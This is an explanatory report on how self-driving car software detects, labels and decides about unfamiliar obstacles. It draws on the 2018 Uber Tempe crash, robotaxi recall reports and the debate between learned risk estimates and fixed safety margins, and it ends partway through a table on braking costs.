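# How self-driving cars should treat obstacles they do not recognise: learned risk estimates and rule-based safety margins

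## From sensor data to a driving plan

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings many times a second, and the software turns those recordings into a path and a speed. Developers have traditionally split this work into modules that run one after another, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists as sensing, mapping and localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception software turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it, and the planner uses that description to choose the car's path and speed. An end-to-end planner is a neural network trained to go from sensor data to a driving path, so it needs no hand-written planning stage. However, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes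 the state of the art as predominantly modular.

Splitting the work into modules makes faults easier to trace and single modules easier to replace, but each module passes on only a summary of what it received. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, points out that this summary is often reduced to a few quantities such as position, velocity and distance, and that modular designs have no practical way yet to stop errors from accumulating between stages. A planner that receives a wrong description usually has no sensor data to check it against.

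### One object, stage by stage

Suppose a mattress has slid off a truck and lies flat in the lane ahead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, lists a fallen mattress among the obstacles that a car's description of the road should contain. Adding the mattress to that description takes several steps, which are unusually easy to follow in the public documentation of Autoware, an open-source driving system.

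The first step is to detect objects in the lidar data, a cloud of points that each have a position in space. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes two detectors that run in parallel by default. One is a neural network that detects the kinds of object it was trained on and outputs a position, shape, class and score for each. The other is a much simpler method that removes the points belonging to the ground and groups neighbouring points among the rest into clusters, without classifying them. Clustering matters for unrecognised obstacles because the standard network has only five classes, which *Autoware in Construction* (2026) lists as cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. If there is a mattress on the road, the network will output either nothing or a wrong class, but the clustering step may output an unclassified object in the right place.

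The tracker then matches each new batch of objects against those it is already tracking, gives every object an identity number and estimates its speed. Autoware's tracker publishes the result ten times a second. It will start a new track from a cluster alone, but it is configured to treat a cluster's size and orientation as unreliable. So the mattress now has an identity number, a position, an estimated speed close to zero and an unreliable outline.

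At some point the software must label the object. Autoware's neural detector does this on detection, while other systems track the object first and label it afterwards. Either way, the label comes from a fixed list. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, a message format for passing labelled objects between programs, has twelve labels, each sent with a probability between 0 and 1. The list includes car, pedestrian and animal, but not mattress. The nearest labels are "unknown", "hazard" (an object that can endanger the drive) and "over-drivable" (something a car can safely run over, such as a leaf). A mattress, seen as a flat, soft, pale rectangle, could plausibly be given any of these three, and the car's next action depends on which label it gets.

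Prediction uses an object's label to estimate where it will be in a few seconds. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how this step worked in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software generally gave an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along the lane, but gave an object labelled "other" no goal. It treated the current position of an "other" object as fixed, and disregarded the object as a possible obstacle unless it was directly on the car's path. That would have worked well enough for a mattress in the middle of the lane, whereas with the label "vehicle" the software could have predicted that the mattress would move along the lane.

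The planner then receives the finished list of objects. For each one, Autoware supplies an identity number, the probability that the object exists, the label with its confidence, position, speed, predicted paths and shape. Planning usually has layers, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides into choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre and computing a trajectory that the car can physically drive. The lower layers handle stopping for a mattress. In Autoware, one module checks whether the object's type calls for a stop and whether the object lies within a set sideways distance of the planned path, with a separate distance for unknown objects. If the mattress meets these conditions and a few others, the module inserts a stopping point in front of it, and the control software turns the new plan into brake pressure.

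Some systems also estimate how much a collision would matter. *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), an engineering post from the self-driving truck company Aurora, describes a learned "avoidance score" for objects that fit no known category. The software computes the score from the object's dimensions, estimated material and motion, so that a truck need not swerve for a plastic bag but will avoid a cinder block. A mattress falls between these cases because it is soft but large enough to do harm under a car's wheels.

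### Four ways to lose it

The car may fail to detect the mattress at all, because it is too low to stand out from the road surface or returns too few lidar points. Filters that remove sensor noise can also remove small real objects, because the two look much alike at a distance. *Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (Jiménez-Bermejo, Godoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to build an occupancy map, which records which parts of space are filled, free or unobserved without needing to identify what fills them. Even so, the software treats a cluster with fewer than a set number of filled cells as noise and changes those cells from "occupied" to "unknown".

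The perception system may also detect the mattress but fail to identify it. It then passes the mattress to the planner as "unknown", and the car's response depends on the rule its designers wrote for unknown objects. That rule may be to stop, to pass with less clearance than the car would give another car, or to ignore the object.

A wrong label is dangerous because the software uses it to predict how an object will move. If the software mistakes a mattress in its lane for a moving car, it expects the lane to clear. The error is worse when the object is moving, because the software can mistake a person crossing the road for a stationary "other" or a cyclist riding along the lane, as happened in Tempe.

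Finally, the software can detect and locate the mattress correctly but rate it harmless, so the car drives into it because the plan allows it to. Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) after one of its robotaxis hit a utility pole. The report includes a low "damage score" for the pole among the conditions for such a collision but does not define the score. At a later stage, the response to a hazard can also be too weak. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane.

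An undetected mattress is a problem for the makers of sensors and detection software. Deciding what a car should do about an object it has already detected is a harder design question. An unrecognised obstacle is an object that the perception system has detected but has either not labelled or labelled wrongly. An under-rated object is one whose estimated risk is lower than its true risk, whatever its label. An object can be both, such as a mattress labelled "over-drivable".

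### Misses and false alarms

This report follows Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues in defining a miss as a dangerous situation that the system treats as safe, and a false alarm, which they call a "ghost", as a safe situation that it treats as dangerous. Both definitions concern the whole situation, not just whether a sensor detected an object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected most misses to come from undetected objects, but a mattress that the software has located to the centimetre and wrongly rated harmless is also a miss. False alarms are dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard at speed for no reason risks being hit from behind.

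When software turns a score into a yes or a no, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Autoware's standard lidar network keeps a detection only if its score reaches 0.35, while one of the system's camera-based detectors uses 0.2. If the lidar network half-mistook the mattress for a car and scored it 0.30, and scored a drifting cloud of exhaust 0.25, a threshold of 0.35 would discard both. The car would then miss the mattress unless the clustering step detected it. A threshold of 0.2 would keep the mattress but also the exhaust, and the car would brake for the exhaust.

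Lowering a threshold can only add detections, so misses fall or stay the same, while false alarms rise or stay the same. Occasionally false alarms don't rise, because nothing harmless scores between the old threshold and the new one, but over thousands of hours on a busy road, something nearly always does. If the exhaust had scored 0.32, no threshold would have kept the mattress and dropped the exhaust. Reducing both errors together takes a score that better separates dangerous things from harmless ones, or a second source of evidence, such as another look a few tenths of a second later, when the car is closer and the lidar returns more points. Waiting for that second look leaves the car less distance in which to respond.

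### What a late decision costs

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration once they do. During the delay the car keeps its speed and covers *vt*. Braking then takes *v/a* seconds, over which the speed falls evenly from *v* to zero. The average speed during braking is *v*/2, so the car covers *v*/2 × *v/a*, or *v*²/(2*a*). Together:

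d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) starts braking after a delay of 0.5 s and slows at 7 m/s², which the NTSB says was the limit Uber had set for its test cars. It travels 10 m during the delay and 28.6 m while braking, so it needs about 39 m to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 30 m/s the same car needs about 79 m.

If the mattress is exactly at that limit, 38.6 m ahead, every extra tenth of a second of software delay leaves the car 2 m less road for braking. To stop in the remaining distance, the car has to brake at v²/(2(d − vt)), which grows faster and faster as that distance shrinks.

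| Delay before braking | Road left for braking | Braking needed to stop in time | Speed at impact if braking stays at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 28.6 m | 7.0 m/s² | no impact |
| 0.75 s | 23.6 m | 8.5 m/s² | 8.4 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 18.6 m | 10.8 m/s² | 11.8 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 8.6 m | 23.3 m/s² | 16.7 m/s |

Tyre grip rules out the braking rates in the lower rows. An ordinary car can brake at about 8 to 10 m/s² on dry asphalt, and much less on a wet road. Half a second of extra delay therefore turns a stop short of the obstacle into a collision at more than half the original speed. Stronger brakes would not help, because the tyres would slide. Software often limits braking before tyre grip does. Autoware's stopping module cancels a planned stop if it would require braking beyond a set limit, since its designers did not intend it for emergencies.

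Sensors can normally detect objects from farther than 39 m away. The lidar on Uber's test car had a range of over 100 m, which at 20 m/s leaves about three seconds for the software to identify an object before it must commit to braking. That is ample time for a computer if the evidence becomes clear during it. At higher speeds the software must decide sooner and from farther away, where measurements are poorest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must immediately brake at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in its lane, but hardly needs to brake if the vehicle is beside the road. An error of 5 m in the vehicle's position, under 4 per cent of the distance, is enough to mistake one case for the other.

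Braking early for every doubtful object means the car will often brake unnecessarily, but if it waits for a firm label, it will sometimes reach an obstacle, such as a mattress, before identifying it. Designers disagree about how to handle this tradeoff. Some would keep acting on estimated risk and improve the estimates with more training data and richer models. Others would impose a safety margin, a distance or speed limit set by rule that the planner may not violate, around every solid object, whatever its label or risk score. A third group would have the planner work directly from occupied space, so that a missing or mistaken label is less likely to cause harm. A fourth group would let a learned planner propose a path and let a separate checker reject it in favour of a fallback, which is either a safer path or a stop.

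## Crashes with objects the sensors had detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The public record of this crash is unusually complete because Uber gave the NTSB data on when the software detected her, how it labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

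| Seconds before impact | Distance from impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 102 m | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 82 m | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 76 m | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
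| 2.6 | 50 m | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The distances are calculated from the car's recorded speeds and may be slightly too long. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the first distance as 350 feet (107 m).

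The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label then lasted for another reading, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, and Uber's software ignored "other" objects outside that path.

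The software could have predicted the collision from her positions alone. She was about 3 m from the central kerb when the radar detected her, and she walked roughly another 9 m, at a brisk pace of about 1.6 m/s, before the car hit her. If the software had kept her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, it could have projected her path into the car's lane seconds before the impact.

She might still have been killed if the software had labelled her correctly. Uber's software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to rely on their measured speed to predict that they would cross, and it could do that only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Yet Uber expected people to cross mid-block. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

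The Tempe crash combined two of the four ways to lose an object. The system failed to identify the pedestrian while it labelled her "other", and it gave her a wrong label the rest of the time.

### The last 1.2 seconds

The software detected an object partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, labelled it "other" and planned to steer around it to the right. Three tenths of a second later, it relabelled the object as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and there was no longer room to do so. The software did not treat the situation as an emergency until then.

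Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, a rate engineers call jerk. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a pause that Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. Its test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB's figures do not show how many of those followed needless braking.

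After the pause, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding either limit. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, so the car responded least in the worst emergencies. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. It was about 22.3 m from the point of impact, rather than the 23 m it would have covered at constant speed, because it was already slowing for a planned turn. A car that brakes steadily at *a* from speed *v* still has speed √(*v*² − 2*ad*) after a distance *d*. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the car would therefore have reached the point of impact at 7.8 m/s.

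Under Uber's jerk limit, the result is much worse. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, after *t* seconds the car has slowed to 19.3 − 2.5*t*² m/s and covered 19.3*t* − 5*t*³/6 metres. It reaches 22.3 m after 1.24 seconds, still travelling at 15.5 m/s.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s (39 mph) |
| Builds up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit at the time | 15.5 m/s (35 mph) |
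| Builds up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s², Uber's later limits | 10.4 m/s (23 mph) |
| 7 m/s² at once | 7.8 m/s (17 mph) |
| 9 m/s² at once | stops 1.6 m short |

The calculated rows leave out the car's gentle slowing, which was already under way. Including it would lower the second row to about 14 m/s and change the others by less than 1 m/s. The last row uses the Tempe police's estimate that this car could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. A delay of less than a tenth of a second would have used up the 1.6 m.

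Removing the one-second pause would have achieved little by itself. With the jerk limit still in place, the car would have hit the woman only 2 or 3 m/s more slowly, and Uber's rule against hard braking that could not prevent a collision would have prevented even that reduction. The best chance to stop came earlier. The car needed about 42 m to stop within both of Uber's limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the software had been detecting her for 3.4 seconds, and its label for her had kept changing for much of that time.

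These figures don't account for the woman's movement, and a slower car would also have given her time to walk clear. That made a large difference when Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The simulation covered 20 variations of her movement, with braking from 1.4 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched Volvo's system off during automated driving because its radars used the same frequency as Uber's, and because the car's brake module could not choose between commands from the two systems.

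Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the results may overstate the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

### What Uber changed, and the official cause

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber had removed the pause, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

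When Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the software correctly identified the woman at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is encouraging, but it is one company's rerun of a crash it had already studied, and so much of the software had changed that we cannot tell which changes mattered. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about faster roads.

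The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, not the software. The operator was distracted by a personal phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the severity of the crash. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

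That verdict makes sense for a test car whose safety depended on a person watching the road. It is less useful for judging a driverless car, where no driver can make up for the software's mistakes. The investigators' findings about the design are more useful for that purpose. They found that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk that its software would misidentify a pedestrian, and that the rule against braking in unavoidable crashes had made testing more dangerous.

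### Waymo's utility pole

The later cases mostly involve driverless robotaxis, and much less information about them is public. A company that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update that the company installs on its own cars, often before it files the report.

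In the crash behind Waymo's June 2024 recall, a robotaxi with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles and listed four conditions, all of which had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
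2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

This is the clearest public case of a crash with an object whose potential for damage the software underestimated. The perception software must have detected the pole to give it a damage score, and that score was too low. But the damage score is undefined, and Waymo listed the cause as "NR" ("not reported"), so outsiders cannot tell whether the software mistook the pole for something soft, misjudged its size or made some other error.

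If the map had contained a hard edge in front of the pole, the low score would apparently not have led to a collision, because the edge would have acted as a fixed boundary regardless of how the software scored the pole. The fourth condition suggests that luck often helped prevent collisions as well. If a bin had stood beside the pole, the car would have avoided the bin and probably missed the pole too.

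For the same reason, nobody outside Waymo can tell how common such errors were. A pole with a low score caused a crash only when the other three conditions also held. Waymo's cars may have under-rated thousands of other poles and missed them because their paths lay elsewhere, or this pole may have been a rare exception. Crash and recall records include only failures that someone noticed, so they can't be used to calculate the share of under-rated objects that cars avoided.

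In the most relevant recall on record, Waymo updated its software to improve its response to poles and similar permanent objects, and added hard edges near them to the map. It did not disclose whether the new software scored poles more accurately or followed a new rule to avoid them whatever their score. These are two of the competing remedies for objects whose risk the software underestimates.

### Flood water, chains and gates

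Waymo's recall over flooded roads followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi came to water too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo, the car detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed. Better detection would not have helped, because the car's plan allowed it to drive into a hazard it had already detected.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduces how often cars encounter floods, but a car that does encounter one may respond as badly as before. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May 2026.

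Collisions with chains and gates are harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how the software detected the object or how it responded. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. None of the 16 caused injuries. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to return few lidar points, so in some cases the software may have failed to detect the barrier. In others it may have detected the barrier but rated it harmless or failed to identify it. Because the causes are uncertain, the 16 collisions cannot simply be added to the count of under-rated objects.

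Waymo had been working to reduce collisions with these barriers before NHTSA opened its investigation. It released the final update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. Waymo reported that collisions had become significantly less likely. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo did not disclose which software version the car was running.

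### Wrong predictions and lost tracks

Software can predict a vehicle's motion wrongly even without the labelling errors seen in Tempe. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup from behind, and a few minutes later, as the tow truck kept going, a second Waymo robotaxi hit it too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the defect to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion and does not mention a wrong label. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Unlike human drivers, all the cars in a fleet can run the same software, so an unusual object that one car misjudges is also dangerous to the next, as the second collision shows.

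The robotaxi company Zoox had a similar failure in Las Vegas in April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that, above 40 mph, its software could overestimate the chance that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the road. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi might have planned its path around the predicted movement, leaving too little time to avoid a collision. A more accurate estimate of the uncertainty in that prediction would have helped more than a better label for the car.

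Software can also detect an object and then lose it. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox admitted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stationary or very slow car could set off without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. The software was no longer detecting the rider when the car moved, but the earlier detection should have been enough to keep it still. In Tempe, Uber's software had also discarded useful evidence, but it did so because the object's label changed.

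### Smoke and plastic posts

In June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire that had not been cordoned off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and describes software that "may not detect and respond to" heavy smoke. This wording could mean that the software failed to detect the smoke, or that it detected the smoke but failed to respond. The car's late braking suggests that it did not detect the scene behind the smoke in time. Zoox reported no injuries and no other event of this kind.

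That event should not count as a crash with a detected object, but it shows that a hazard need not be solid, which matters for any rule about keeping clear of solid things. Fire scenes are also not especially unusual places for a car to be. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare or extreme cases.

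A video from Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2026 shows a Tesla robotaxi creeping forward, backing up, creeping forward again, then driving through a row of plastic posts that marked off a kerb extension and carrying on. The hesitation suggests that the software had detected something, but the video does not prove it. If it had, the software may have classified the posts as soft enough to drive over, or a person may have made that decision. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, nobody sat behind the wheel, but it is unclear whether a remote operator authorised the manoeuvre. The article suggests a problem with Tesla's mapping, but this is also a guess. Because the cause is uncertain, the case can only be classified as a collision with the posts.

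### Closed lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

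Failing to recognise the zone would be an identification error. Giving it too low a priority is similar to underestimating its risk, except that a planner may rate a closed lane as dangerous and still enter it because it rates something in the open lane as worse. The error is then in the comparison between the two risks. A fixed margin around solid objects would not necessarily prevent this, since a car can pass between two cones without touching either, and the lane beyond may be empty for some distance.

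Waymo's school-bus recall may be another such conflict. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software had evidently detected the bus, since the cars had stopped for it. In describing the defect, Waymo noted that it had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles. That sensible rule may therefore have overridden a more important one about waiting for children.

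In June 2026 Waymo began to install software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. The problem then recurred, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury, but California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles and had no final remedy at the end of November.

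The eleven incidents after the update show that correcting the software after one set of failures did not reliably prevent similar ones a few months later. The update may still have helped, but Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly before and after it, so nobody can compare the two rates.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If the car moved because it could no longer detect the officer, this was another case of the system losing track of something it had detected. Waymo had finished installing the remedy on 6 November. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's earlier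 update for school buses failed, because most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

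## The case for acting on estimated risk

Recall reports describe objects that a car should have avoided, but leave out the plastic bags, heaps of leaves, manhole steam and low branches that cars pass or drive through every day without harm. Lidar can detect all of these, and a bag in the wind can move towards the car. A car that treated each of them as a wall could hardly drive down a tree-lined street in autumn.

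A rule to keep clear of anything solid still depends on an estimate. Sensors measure distance, brightness and speed rather than solidity, so the software has to infer whether a grey shape is a crumpled tarpaulin or a lump of concrete. If it mistakes concrete for a tarpaulin, the rule won't apply and the car may drive into it. Supporters of learned estimates can therefore argue that a fixed rule also contains a risk estimate, but a cruder one that ignores much of the evidence. The best reply is that solidity may be easier to judge than harm, particularly for an unfamiliar object.

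Estimates also let a planner compare hazards. Suppose a leafy branch hangs over the right side of the lane while a cyclist rides on the left. A rule that requires a metre of clearance from both may leave no path, so the car stops in the road. A planner that estimates both risks can let the car brush the leaves to give the cyclist more room. Waymo makes a similar judgement about large animals, where its priority is to reduce the potential for injury to people, according to the WSJ's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024).

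### Tesla's and Waymo's arguments

Tesla makes the boldest case for learned estimates. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, favours a single network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. One of his reasons, quoted in a critic's blog post, *Introduction: A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, is that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. His example is a large puddle, which a car can either drive through or avoid by moving briefly into the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the road ahead is visibly empty and the puddle is big enough to be worth avoiding. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for every puddle size and sight distance, whereas recordings of human drivers contain many such decisions. In *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls these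 choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between two harms.

Elluswamy also argues that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. A modular planner cannot take into account that a mattress is soft if the summary it receives leaves out softness. In a single network, training adjusts every stage according to the error in the final output, so the early stages can learn to keep details that improve the driving.

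The network must turn a very large input into two commands, the next steering command and the next acceleration. Sina's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a talk Elluswamy gave in June 2026, describes seven five-megapixel cameras recording 36 frames a second, with 30 seconds of history. Divided into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, this footage makes about 1.5 billion pieces of input, which Elluswamy rounded to 2 billion. His solution is to use data from Tesla's fleet, which had driven 10.8 billion miles with the software and had recorded rare events such as a child falling off a bicycle into the road. The network also outputs a map of occupied space, a list of objects and reasons in plain language. These help engineers find an error, but they do not by themselves stop the car from acting on it.

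Waymo shares part of this view. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends a few large models that let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. For rare scenes, Waymo adds a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. The model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Such broad training is perhaps the best reason to expect learned estimates to cope with a mattress, because the model has probably encountered many mattresses, even if few were on roads. However, Waymo finds these models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so they can only inform the faster software.

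Waymo also does not leave the final decision to a learned planner. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. A separate layer of software therefore checks every path the planner proposes.

Both companies cite good safety records. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. Sina gives Tesla's figures for North America as 5.1 million miles per major collision with its software engaged, against a US average of 699,000. But Waymo's cars have the separate check and Tesla's had a driver ready to take over, so neither record shows how well learned estimates work alone. These averages are also weak evidence of how the cars handle unfamiliar objects, such as the log that a Tesla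 drove over at 32 mph, according to an owner's account in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026).

### Weighing objects without a score

An end-to-end planner may never compute a number like Waymo's damage score. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke describes EMMA, a Waymo research model that takes camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's past motion, and outputs the points the car should pass through next. This design does not require a separate risk score.

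The simplest way to train such a planner is imitation. Engineers feed it recorded sensor data, compare its path with the one the human driver took, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. If the drivers carried on over plastic bags but steered round cinder blocks, training pushes the network to do the same.

Engineers can still measure how much weight the planner gives an object by removing the object from the input, running the planner again and seeing how much the path changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) did this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, using a planner they had trained only to predict where recorded vehicles went. Removing close or fast vehicles changed the prediction more than removing distant or slow ones, although the researchers had written no rule about distance or speed. Their planner worked from a map and the outlines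 of labelled objects, so the result shows that a planner can learn sensible weights by imitation, but not that it can do so for objects without labels.

Rare objects are harder to learn this way. If one recorded clip in a million contains a mattress, and the planner's error on that clip is 1,000 times its usual error, the average error rises by only 0.1 per cent, so training does little to correct the mistake. The network can also learn the wrong cue. In a hypothetical example from the critic's post, a planner has learned to steer around large dark, reflective patches because they are usually puddles, so it swerves for a sheet of black plastic.

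Reinforcement learning can help with both problems. The software, like Waymo's, drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Engineers can simulate as many mattresses as they like and set penalties for collisions and needless stops. The network then learns which action scores better on average. But the simulator has to contain the right objects, and the penalty for hitting each one has to reflect the harm it would cause. If a simulated car can drive over a mattress without a penalty, the planner will learn to do the same on the road.

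### When a stop is worth its cost

If the software estimates risk explicitly, we can calculate when the car should brake. Let *p* be the probability that the object ahead is dangerous to hit. Let C_hit be the loss from hitting a dangerous object, and C_brake the loss from stopping for a harmless one. We assume for now that braking always prevents the collision and that a necessary stop causes no loss.

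If the car drives on, its expected cost is *p* × C_hit. If it brakes, it pays C_brake only when the object turns out to be harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_brake. Braking is cheaper when

p × C_hit > (1 − p) × C_brake

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

p > C_brake/(C_brake + C_hit)

If a collision is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a collision probability of 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001. A car that follows this rule is cautious, since it will make up to 999 needless stops to prevent one collision.

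The rule fails when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a mattress has a true risk of 0.2, but the software estimates it at 0.0005. The table gives the expected losses, counting one needless stop as 1.

| Risk used in the calculation | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (the software's score) | 0.50 | 1.00 | drive on |
| 0.001 (the threshold) | 1.00 | 1.00 | equal |
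| 0.002 | 2.00 | 1.00 | brake |
| 0.2 (the true risk) | 199.8 | 0.8 | brake |

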